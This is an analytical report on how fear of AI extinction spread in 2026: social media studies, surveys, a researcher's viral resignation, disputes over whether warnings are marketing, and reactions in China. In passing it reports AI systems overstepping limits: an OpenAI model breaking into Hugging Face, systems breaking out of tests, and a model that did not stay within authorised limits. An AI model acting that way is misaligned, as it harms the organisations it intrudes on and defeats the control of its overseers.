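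For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Campaigners turned to social media videos only recently, so the argument did not reach powerful people mainly by going viral. ControlAI, one of the campaign groups, got just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single video that it paid a popular creator to make got 1.6 million. The group was paying for amplification, which suggests that the message was not spreading far by itself.

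Some of the same material is also read in China. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* estimates that AI 2027 and *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Amodei, each probably had more than a million readers there. Major technology and financial outlets covered them at length, and the liveliest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. This shows that an American text can find an interested audience abroad, but a million readers is less than 0.1% of China's population, so it is weak evidence of what most Chinese people think.

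### How often social media users discuss catastrophe

Even if specialists developed the argument, social media could have spread it to everyone else. The most direct evidence comes from a study of roughly 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, which had more than two billion views in total. *Memes > Doom* searched for words associated with liking or disliking AI, transcribed the videos and used language models to sort them, with thresholds set using samples checked by hand. Videos that embraced AI, labeled "adopter" content, outnumbered hostile "resister" videos by about three to one.

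The researchers weighted each subject by how many views its videos had. These are the main subjects of the resister videos:

| Subject | Share of resister content |
|---|---|
| Theft from artists and harm to creative work | 22% |
| Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Job losses | 13% |
| General dislike of AI | 13% |
| Existential risk | 8% |
| Energy and data centres | 6% |

If resister videos attracted about a quarter of the views, existential risk accounted for about 2 percent of the total:

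0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02

Even this share may be too high. One example in the existential risk category is about a new Anthropic model getting into the wrong hands, which is a worry about misuse, and another calls AI demonic. On the other hand, none of the examples comes from the September warnings, and those warnings may have raised the share.

The three-to-one ratio is less reliable. A reader objected that the study counts people who use AI to make funny videos as supporters of AI. Those memes and effects make up 43 percent of the adopter content, and leaving them out would reduce the ratio to about 1.7 to one (3 × 0.57). The ratio also depends on the choice of search words, but neither problem makes existential risk a major subject.

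The videos that did discuss it often featured well-known people such as Hinton, or summarised what they had said. The fear on these platforms therefore seems to come largely from experts and executives whose views creators repeat, and less from ordinary users frightening one another.

Older and smaller studies of Twitter, now called X, also found that catastrophe was a minor subject. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) collected 300 tweets over three weeks in spring 2019, of which 172 were about AI. Eight of those, or 5 percent, were about existential risk, close to the numbers about economic inequality (six) and discrimination (seven). With so few tweets, the true share could have been anywhere from about 2 to 9 percent. Still, some people were already tweeting about existential risk from AI three and a half years before ChatGPT was released.

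*Method, Mind, and Morality* draws on 1.4 million tweets about AI posted between January 2018 and April 2023. Software found a cluster of words that the researchers labelled "existential risk", and the words closest to its centre were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out". Finding "utopia" there suggests that people who wrote about the end of humanity used much the same vocabulary as people who hoped for paradise, and some people probably did both.

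Reddit is made up of thousands of separate forums, and one of them, r/ControlProblem, is devoted to the fear of losing control of AI. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) collected 3,434 posts from it and 50,374 from r/artificial, a general AI forum that is seven years older. Users can also discuss catastrophe elsewhere on the site, but when *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) sorted Reddit comments by topic, the largest group was about whether AI is conscious or intelligent, narrowly ahead of AI in games. The other most widespread topics were the AI industry and the automation of jobs. *AI as a threat?* (2025) studied 72 forums for particular occupations and found many people worried about being replaced and a growing number using AI in their work.

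Reddit users often complain about AI. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) rated 38 percent of posts about chatbots negative and 20 percent positive. The negative share of posts about OpenAI rose from 27 percent in late 2022 to 46 percent in late 2025. These posts are about products, though, and complaining that the latest ChatGPT has got worse is different from fearing that AI will soon become too powerful.

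Studies of Chinese platforms have mostly measured tone, and their results conflict. *Last Week with ChatGPT* (2023) found that most posts about AI on Weibo, a microblogging site, were neutral and 18.4 percent were negative. *Public emotions on Internet* (2023) found that more than half of posts were positive on every AI topic it examined, both on Weibo and on the video site Bilibili, while users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were hostile to new technology. The two studies sampled different posts and used different software, and either difference could explain their conflicting results for Weibo. Neither measured how often people wrote about catastrophe.

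### Why posts are a poor sample of people

Most users of a platform post rarely and a few post constantly, so a count of posts can badly misrepresent the people who wrote them. Suppose that 1,000 people discuss AI, that 20 of them fear catastrophe and post 50 times each, and that the other 980 post once:

20 × 50 = 1,000 fearful posts

980 × 1 = 980 other posts

Two percent of the people would then have written just over half of the posts. Enthusiasts, including people who sell AI courses, can also write a disproportionate share. Automated accounts make this imbalance worse because one person can run hundreds of them.

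Researchers can limit the problem, but each method has a drawback. *Method, Mind, and Morality* analysed only tweets from verified accounts, which more reliably belonged to real people and organisations. But before 2023 Twitter mostly verified public figures, journalists and companies, so the tweets are better evidence about those groups than about the public. The data end in April 2023, when Twitter shut down the service academics had used to collect tweets. Researchers therefore know much less about discussion on X since then, although the September alarm began there.

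Platforms also influence what people see. A video's view count partly reflects how widely the platform recommended it, and some of the viewers will have scrolled past or hated it. *Fear Doesn't Go Viral, It Lingers* (2026) examined 97,234 TikTok videos about food and found that those calling ordinary foods "toxic" or "poison" reached fewer people than the others. The result is a reason not to take for granted, as critics often do, that recommendation systems favour fear, though fear of AI might spread differently from fear of food.

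Even a large collection of videos is a tiny part of what people post. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Ruths and colleagues, 2025) estimates that users published 269 million posts in one day, based on a method that captures more than 99 percent of the posts from a chosen period. A sample of 25,000 can still represent those posts well if researchers draw it at random, as in an opinion poll. A keyword search is not random, and it misses every video that discusses the end of the world without using the search terms.

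Comparing countries is also difficult because their platforms have different users. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024), which compared Weibo with Twitter, warns that results from one platform per country may not apply more widely. A difference between Weibo and Twitter could reflect a difference between China and the United States, or only between the two platforms' users.

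### Internet use and concern about AI

Surveys avoid some of these problems because they include people who never post. In many of the 25 countries that Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, people who were online almost constantly were less likely than others to be mainly concerned about AI in daily life, and they were generally more likely to be mainly excited. The gap in concern was especially large in Greece, where 20 percent of near-constant users were mainly concerned, compared with 52 percent of people who were online less often. The reverse pattern, which we would expect if time online made people afraid of AI, was less common.

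Age probably explains much of the Greek gap. Only 18 percent of Greeks under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 45 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 59 percent of those aged 50 and over, and young people spend more time online. Suppose that half of the near-constant users were under 35 and the other half were aged 35 to 49. Going by age alone, about 32 percent of them would have been concerned:

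0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 45 = 31.5

The actual figure was 20 percent, so on that assumption heavy users were calmer than their age would predict. If heavy users were younger than assumed, the gap between the predicted and actual figures would be smaller. In several countries, people who were online less often were less likely to answer the question, which could distort the comparison in either direction.

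Pew compared very heavy internet users with everyone else. The "less often" group includes people who go online several times a day, and many of its members see plenty of social media. The comparison therefore can't show what people who are offline think.

People who know more about AI weren't more worried about it in general either. In every country in the 2025 survey, near-constant internet users were more likely to have heard or read a lot about AI. In Poland, 68 percent of near-constant users had, compared with 26 percent of other people. In many countries, people who had heard a lot were also more likely to be mainly excited, including 39 percent of them in South Korea, compared with 19 percent of those who had heard a little. Enthusiasm may lead people to read about AI, rather than the other way round.

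The 2026 results on jobs are less reassuring. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) found that in around half of the 37 countries surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect it to reduce the number of jobs. This is partly because people who had heard less were more often unsure.

According to Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), a median of 50 percent of people in high-income countries had heard a lot about AI, compared with 27 percent in middle-income countries, and concern was also higher in the richer group. This does not show that hearing about AI worries people, because rich countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways, and better-informed people within a country can be less worried, as they were in South Korea.

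Changes over time fit the exposure explanation better. Concern has risen sharply among young Americans since 2024, and Pew Research Center found that their awareness of AI has grown faster since 2022 than that of Americans aged 50 and over. In Sweden, Pew found that under-35s were much less concerned than people aged 50 and over in 2025 but had caught up a year later. Concern also rose among the young in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia. Young people are the most connected generation, and what they see online could be making them more uneasy, but the job market or using AI at work or university could also explain the rise.

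These figures are all about AI in daily life. The evidence on fear of extinction is limited and mixed. Young Americans and frequent users of AI were the more worried groups in 2023, while in Germany and Russia older people are more worried about extinction or loss of control. The surveys count against the idea that more time online means more fear, but they are compatible with a fear that starts online and reaches everyone else through television, newspapers and conversation.

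### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

A warning spread this way in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the first stage of training large AI models. On the evening of 8 September, he posted seven messages on X. He wrote that he had resigned from Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

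Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, had already reported this by 12:33 a.m. San Francisco time on 9 September. Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Hubinger's estimate assumed no stronger regulation or coordinated slowdown, and Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent on the same assumption. Two other Anthropic safety researchers also backed Coxon's account.

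People with large followings then shared the posts. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı*, a report by Turkey's state broadcaster, names the billionaire Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and the commentators Alex Berenson and Krystal Ball. Outlets in other countries quoted the posts at length, including Indulgexpress in India and the Croatian-language Dalmacija Danas, so people could read the warning without using X.

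The story spread further on television the same day. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes how Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September, and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." By then Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was describing an "online panic" among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

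Politicians responded within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

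Earlier resignations over AI safety had drawn far smaller audiences. The first two figures come from Lichtenberg and the third from paddo:

| Who resigned | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, from OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, from Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, from Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million in five days |

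X can count several views from the same person, and a view means only that the post appeared on a screen. Lichtenberg is therefore wrong when he at one point treats Coxon's views as "over 100 million accounts". Coxon's thread still had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, and around four times as many as all the existential risk videos in *Memes > Doom* combined, if those videos received 2 percent of two billion views.

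### Why this warning spread

Neither new facts nor Coxon's standing can explain the size of his audience. He offered little new evidence, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that he had shared no screenshots, emails or specific examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He was also much less senior than Leike and Hinton.

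Lichtenberg's first explanation is that the public had become more willing to listen. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March 2026, and by September many Americans already distrusted the industry. There was no such backlash when Hinton resigned in 2023. This explanation is plausible, but most objections to data centres concern electricity, water and noise, and people can object on those grounds without expecting AI to kill them. The AI systems that had broken out of tests over the summer may have done more to make the warning believable, as may the quick agreement of Coxon's colleagues, which made it harder to dismiss him as one disgruntled employee.

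His second explanation is a cascade, in which people believe something because others seem to believe it. Suppose each person has a private hunch about whether a warning is serious, all the hunches are equally reliable, and people give their opinions one after another. The first two happen to think the warning is serious and say so. The third suspects it isn't, but she has heard two opinions against her own, so she reasonably goes along with them. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after him. A thousand people may end up agreeing, but their agreement is no better evidence than the first two opinions were.

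A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 169 million views don't show whether Coxon was right or whether the alarm was irrational. The post may also have spread because the platform or a few large accounts boosted it early, in which case a nearly identical post without that boost could have gone largely unseen. One episode isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

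### Whether opinion moved

Within two weeks, 69 percent of Americans had followed the news, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Only about a fifth of American adults use X, where the story began, so at least about 48 percent must have followed it without using X. Other media therefore did much to spread an alarm that started online.

It is much harder to show that the alarm changed what people believe. The polls of September and October 2026 found widespread fear of extinction, but there were no earlier results for the same questions to compare with. Pollsters did repeat some general questions in the same words, and the answers barely changed. Fear of extinction may still have grown, but a nationwide panic about AI should have changed those answers more.

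Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement could provide a better test. Pew last asked it in late June 2026, before the alarm, and another sample of about 3,500 people should be large enough to detect a change of 3 or 4 points.

A rough precedent is *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay that Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, published on X in February 2026. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people understood how Covid-19 was about to change their lives, and warned that AI would soon take over much of the work done at a computer. The essay drew tens of millions of views, and Sharma's resignation the same month drew about a million. One difference is that Shumer wrote mostly about his readers' jobs and gave them advice, while Sharma warned in general terms that "the world is in peril".

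The share of Americans who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI rose by only 2 points between June 2025 and June 2026, which could be due to chance. A large and lasting effect from Shumer's essay should have shown up in those surveys, but they would have missed a short-lived jump in between. The essay was mainly about work, and the share of Americans who think AI will lead to fewer jobs rose by 7 points between 2024 and 2026, with the largest rise among those under 35. But Pew has only those two readings, and layoffs, new products and other people's warnings during those two years could also explain the rise.

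## Who promotes the fear and who dismisses it

When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development on 12 September 2026, his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, two of his main competitors, soon agreed with him. Companies don't normally describe their own products as a threat to civilisation, and many commentators concluded that these three were doing it for money.

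### How a warning could pay

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a company that warns its product could end civilisation is also telling investors how powerful the product is. Asked in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) whether apocalyptic warnings are an economic strategy, she said yes. In her view, people who predict doom and people who promise utopia both say that all-powerful machines are inevitable and imminent, which pressures customers to buy soon.

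Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) discusses an alarming story from OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has since repeated the story. The card left out the human prompts and interventions involved. The magazine suggests that companies volunteer such material because it is "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, but it doesn't reveal OpenAI's motive, because someone who sincerely wanted to alert people to a danger might have cut the same details.

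Warnings might also lead to rules that protect the companies giving them. The Polish technology site Spider's Web argued in September 2026 that if governments treat AI like nuclear weapons, they will write the rules with the few Californian companies that understand it best. It said a small European or Asian start-up would fail to get a licence because it couldn't guarantee humanity's safety. Even a fair rule can favour large companies if it costs every company the same amount. A 10 million dollar safety audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company with sales of 10 billion dollars, and half the revenue of one with sales of 20 million. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rule only to companies that train the most powerful models, so the details of a proposal are better evidence of whether it protects large companies than their support for it.

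The third possible benefit is distraction. In KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender says regulators should be looking at the harm AI already does to the environment, workers, education and healthcare. She and her co-authors have said much the same since 2023, when they responded within days to the open letter calling for a pause. The experiments on readers mostly found no distraction, though they couldn't test whether regulators were distracted.

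### Philip Ball and the question of expertise

The marketing argument is strongest when it doesn't accuse anyone of lying, because a company can profit from its staff's sincere worries. The British science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But he cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says existential warnings may create a smokescreen for present dangers whether or not anyone intends it.

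This version avoids the main weakness of UnHerd's 2023 claim that the billionaires were pretending, but it is much harder to test because almost any warning, sincere or not, fits it.

Ball also objects to how people describe accidents. Newspapers wrote that an OpenAI model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that the company had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Calling the model rogue therefore draws attention away from OpenAI's mistakes. Those mistakes are a good reason to hold the company responsible, but they don't show that the danger is small, because careless engineering could well contribute to an AI catastrophe.

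In his October essay, Ball takes up Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The complaint is that reporters assume the people who build AI know best whether it will kill everyone. Ball says that almost nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at a risk of more than 10 percent. When CNN asked Coxon how extinction could happen, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, which anyone could have read about. Bender has a point, since industry figures have long appeared in AI news more often than academics. But people inside the companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased systems behave. That knowledge helps them judge what the systems can do, but it is less help in estimating the odds of human extinction decades or even years from now.

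### The warnings are older than the companies

Turing, Wiener and Good warned about machines escaping control decades before companies sold chatbots. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" was marketing from the start. In her account, John McCarthy and his colleagues chose it for their 1955 grant proposal because it would appeal to a funder and distance them from cybernetics, the field of Wiener, one of the earliest people to warn about intelligent machines.

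According to the subtitle of Ball's October essay, the AI industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, but the essay also mentions earlier warnings by Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. In 2015, the year he and Musk founded OpenAI, Altman called superintelligence "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*. Channel 4 News' *The race to control AI* describes OpenAI as a supposed non-profit that the two men created in response to Google's lead. Some of the companies that critics now accuse of inventing the fear were therefore created partly because of it.

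This history also supports part of Bender's argument. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) calls doomers and boosters two sides of the same coin, and many of those who fear superintelligence and those building it came from the same small circles. But shared origins don't make the belief false. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes the odder habits of Yudkowsky's online community, including its Harry Potter fan fiction, but explicitly declines to dismiss him because of them.

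### Stakes and motives

Some people lose by warning of AI catastrophe. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and Coxon said that he quit Anthropic before his equity vested. Others who promote the fear seem unlikely to be doing so on behalf of AI companies, because they want policies that would badly hurt them. Senator Sanders has called for breaking up OpenAI and proposed a moratorium on new data centres, according to The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*. Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) reports that in September Sanders joined Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who agrees with Sanders on little else, at an event to push for human-controlled AI.

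Almost everyone in the argument has some stake in it. Soares and Yudkowsky have a book to sell about AI killing everyone, Bender and Hanna have one called *The AI Con*, and campaign groups need donations.

A speaker's motive can't settle whether a claim is true, but it should affect how much weight the claim gets from a listener who can't judge the technical arguments. Take a listener who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is serious. If a company would give the same warning whether or not the danger was serious, the warning should leave her at 5 percent. Now suppose that a warning costs an insider his job, and that insiders would give it half the time if the danger were serious and a tenth of the time if it weren't. Her estimate should then rise to about 21 percent:

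(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.21

These numbers are invented, but they show why costly warnings deserve more attention than free ones.

### What the companies did in 2026

According to Axios, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Reuters reported in September that the company was shelving the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Both decisions seem too expensive to be just advertising, since OpenAI could have published a frightening blog post for free.

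Marketing doesn't explain these actions well, but fear of extinction isn't the only other explanation. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into another company, and any business might stop work after that to avoid lawsuits and lost customers. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI worried about losing control of its agents in the near future, but much weaker evidence that it expects people to lose control of AI permanently.

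Anthropic's decision to withhold another model, Claude Mythos, is more ambiguous. In a CBS News clip that opens the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the company says Mythos is too powerful and dangerous to release to the public. Withholding it cost Anthropic sales, but the announcement was also good publicity.

Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax* reports that anxiety about AI contributed to a fall in stock markets on 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. If the warnings were an advertisement, the fall suggests they didn't work on investors that day. This is weak evidence, though, because markets fall for many reasons and Anthropic had no public share price.

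Anthropic's share sale fits better with the view that its warnings are marketing. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reported in September that plenty of experts saw the warnings as hype to boost the company before the sale, and it listed on Wall Street on 19 November. A company that sincerely thought the AI race was too fast would also have a reason not to raise more money for it. But if Anthropic only wanted a high share price, it probably would not have told investors two months before the sale that its business should slow down.

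According to New Humanist, AI leaders seem to believe that their own superintelligence will save humanity and their rivals' will destroy it. In 2016, for instance, Musk accused Google DeepMind of wanting "one mind to rule the world", and he now says the public can trust xAI to build superintelligence. Such a belief would explain, without assuming deceit, why AI leaders warn about superintelligence while racing to build it.

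### Trump's "hoax"

President Trump posted about AI six times on 14 September. Calling himself "the Hoax Buster", he said that fear of AI destroying the world was even wilder than the Russia investigation or what he calls the global warming scam. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump then phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

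He was less absolute than the headlines suggested. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* quotes him as saying in the same call that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently, though without stopping an industry. But he rejected new rules and gave no technical reason for thinking AI would stay under control. His arguments were about who was giving the warnings and what they wanted.

According to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, Trump wrote that the people who warn about AI and object to data centres are the same people who warned about climate change. This can't be true of Amodei, Altman and Musk, whose companies depend on data centres. The Dossier makes a narrower argument, naming some people who gave both warnings, including the environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The comparison discredits the AI warnings only if the climate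 warnings were wrong. Some campaigners' predictions for specific dates failed, but the planet has warmed much as climate scientists expected.

Trump's allies disagree about who is behind the supposed hoax. His adviser David Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials, and he and his co-hosts on a podcast suggested that the September alarm was a "psyop" tied to the elections. Channel 4 News reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the call for a slowdown as a plot by the big companies to squash smaller ones. Spider's Web made a similar argument.

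The left-wing critics want nearly the opposite of what Trump wants. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asks whether the apocalypse is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power. His guest Gebru, a computer scientist, says the huge data centres aren't really necessary. Trump thinks people are spreading the fear to stop data centres, while Duran suspects they are spreading it to get them built. Both could be partly right about particular people, but they can't both be right about the main source of the fear.

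### Chip makers, investors and political money

People who dismiss the danger often have money at stake too. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world by selling chips for AI, and a slowdown in AI development would reduce demand for them. At a summit hosted by King Charles in Scotland, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a general slowdown and said that companies should hold back a product that isn't safe enough and "keep engineering". That is sensible advice if engineers notice the problem in time, but people who fear loss of control doubt that they will.

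CBN quotes Brad Gerstner, who heads the investment firm Altimeter Capital, complaining about "hyperbolic scare tactics". Peter Thiel, who has invested in OpenAI and the data company Palantir, was among the first to warn that fear would lead to too much regulation. New Humanist takes his argument seriously despite his investments, because frightened governments have often taken emergency powers. It would be inconsistent to dismiss Thiel's argument because of his investments but not Amodei's warnings because he sells AI.

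Opponents of regulation also appeal to fear, warning that China will win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg did this before the Senate in 2018, when he was questioned after a scandal over Facebook users' data. He argued that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Trump made a similar point about AI in September 2026.

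Both sides have also spent heavily. *AI Safety Newsletter #62*, from the Center for AI Safety, a group that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Silicon Valley executives and investors were putting more than $100 million into a pro-AI super PAC, a US political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was an early backer, so money from OpenAI's leadership was supporting lighter rules a year before Altman agreed that the industry should slow down.

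On the other side, existential risk groups have received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so Sacks is right that the cause is well funded. The two totals don't show which side has more influence, because one is for elections and the other covers years of grants to non-profits. Some of the donors also have ties to the AI industry. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype, has funded research on existential risk for years, and he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He would gain if Anthropic did well, but he was giving money to the cause before Anthropic existed.

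### How commentators abroad see the argument

The Spider's Web essay presents the fear as an American export. It describes a Church of the Latter Days of Silicon Valley that trades in fear and hope, and accuses Washington of using fear of China to win subsidies and tax breaks for technology companies. These accusations conflict, because the race with China is an argument against ever slowing down, yet the essay also accuses Altman and Amodei of scaring people with calls for a slowdown. The companies may have used whichever story suited them at the time, but then fear of extinction can't be their whole sales pitch.

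*AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, published on the Irish site TechCentral.ie, also argues that talk of doom inflates the sellers' claims, though it gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt. The best-known French sceptic, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, rejects the danger itself rather than blaming Americans for the fear. New Humanist reports that he puts the odds of doom below those of an asteroid strike. He was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, so he also had a stake.

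In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"*, an essay in the Chinese newsletter China Tech Bite, Zhou (2026) describes the American debate as a struggle over who gets to define "safety" and write the rules. Zhou suspects everyone, including AI companies that call for a slowdown and hardware companies that deny the risk, and complains that the public has no part in the negotiations. The essay is more even-handed than most American accounts, but it describes what each side might gain and leaves open whether the danger is real.

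Other Chinese reactions were more hostile. According to the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, the New York Times found that people in China tend to see the warnings either as typically Western or as "fear marketing" meant to hold Chinese companies back. It also found reasons unrelated to American motives. One woman said the authorities can cut off a whole city's electricity in an instant, so it is hard to persuade the Communist Party that something inside a computer is a threat. Her argument addresses the fear of losing control, but it assumes that officials would spot the problem early and that the AI would be running somewhere they could reach.

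Chinese officials also have interests in this debate. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes an essay by the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, which lists AI's dangers in order, starting with deepfakes and influence operations that could upset social stability, followed by cyber threats. The essay doesn't mention extinction. A government that wants both fast growth and tight control of information has good reason to rank the dangers that way. It might still gain from a slowdown, provided the Americans slowed down too.

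### Europeans and Chinese who share the concern

Several of the people who did most to spread the warning are European, including Hinton, Coxon and Bostrom, though Hinton and Coxon worked for American companies. It is therefore fair to say that American companies have been at the centre of the alarm, but people from other countries also helped develop the argument and believe it.

Some senior scientists in China have publicly shared the concern. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2024 Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, co-wrote an article in *Science* with Hinton and Bengio that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. These scientists were not selling Anthropic's products, but they are a small and distinguished group, and an AI safety researcher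 at Tsinghua told The New York Times that the Chinese industry often ignores such discussions.

Chinese state media have covered the subject. The Global Times reported on the warnings from Anthropic's researchers two days after Coxon's posts, in an article translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that The Paper, another state outlet, covered both AI 2027 and Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

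A Chinese engineer can both fear advanced AI and distrust the Americans who warn about it. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu feared that a few companies would control the best AI and leave everyone else with weak versions. He thought that letting Anthropic control the most advanced systems would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Commenters on Chinese technology forums mostly supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of risk as alarmist. Yet Liu's comparison makes sense only if AI could become enormously powerful, which is one of the main premises of the warnings. He also said that he kept working because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, a reason many American researchers also give.

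## What AI researchers and forecasters believe, by region

Many AI researchers fear AI catastrophe, which suggests that the fear is not just a popular panic. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and the median answer was 10 percent. The group published the results in September 2026, during the alarm over Coxon's resignation, but that alarm can't have influenced the answers because researchers gave them 21 months earlier.

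AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round of a survey that Katja Grace has led since 2016. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They received 2,052 responses (10 percent). After removing those from people invited by mistake, they analysed the remaining 1,580.

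The survey randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly describes the very similar 2023 survey, gives the wording:

- The general version asked how likely it was that advances in AI would one day wipe out humanity or leave it in a state of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".
- The control version asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome.
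- The dated version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

The median answer to the general version in 2024 was 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. The mean was higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers. Across all three versions, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

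| Round | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar | Year by which researchers saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% (question about "extremely bad outcomes") | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 overstates the change. Kestin and Soares give the 2023 mean as 16.2 percent, so the mean rose by only about 2 points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once more than half of them say 10 or higher. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave an answer that high.

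The 2016 result is more relevant to the claim that the fear is a recent panic. Researchers' median estimate was already 5 percent, more than six years before the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter made AI catastrophe a popular subject.

### Researchers educated in Asia

Frey writes in The Korea Times that in the 2024 survey, researchers educated in Asia rated the risk higher than those educated in North America or Europe. If the fear were American, researchers trained in the United States should have rated it highest. Frey gives no regional figures, but AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2023. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected human-level machines sooner and gave higher median estimates of extinction or disempowerment. The medians for people who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia were all at least 5 percent.

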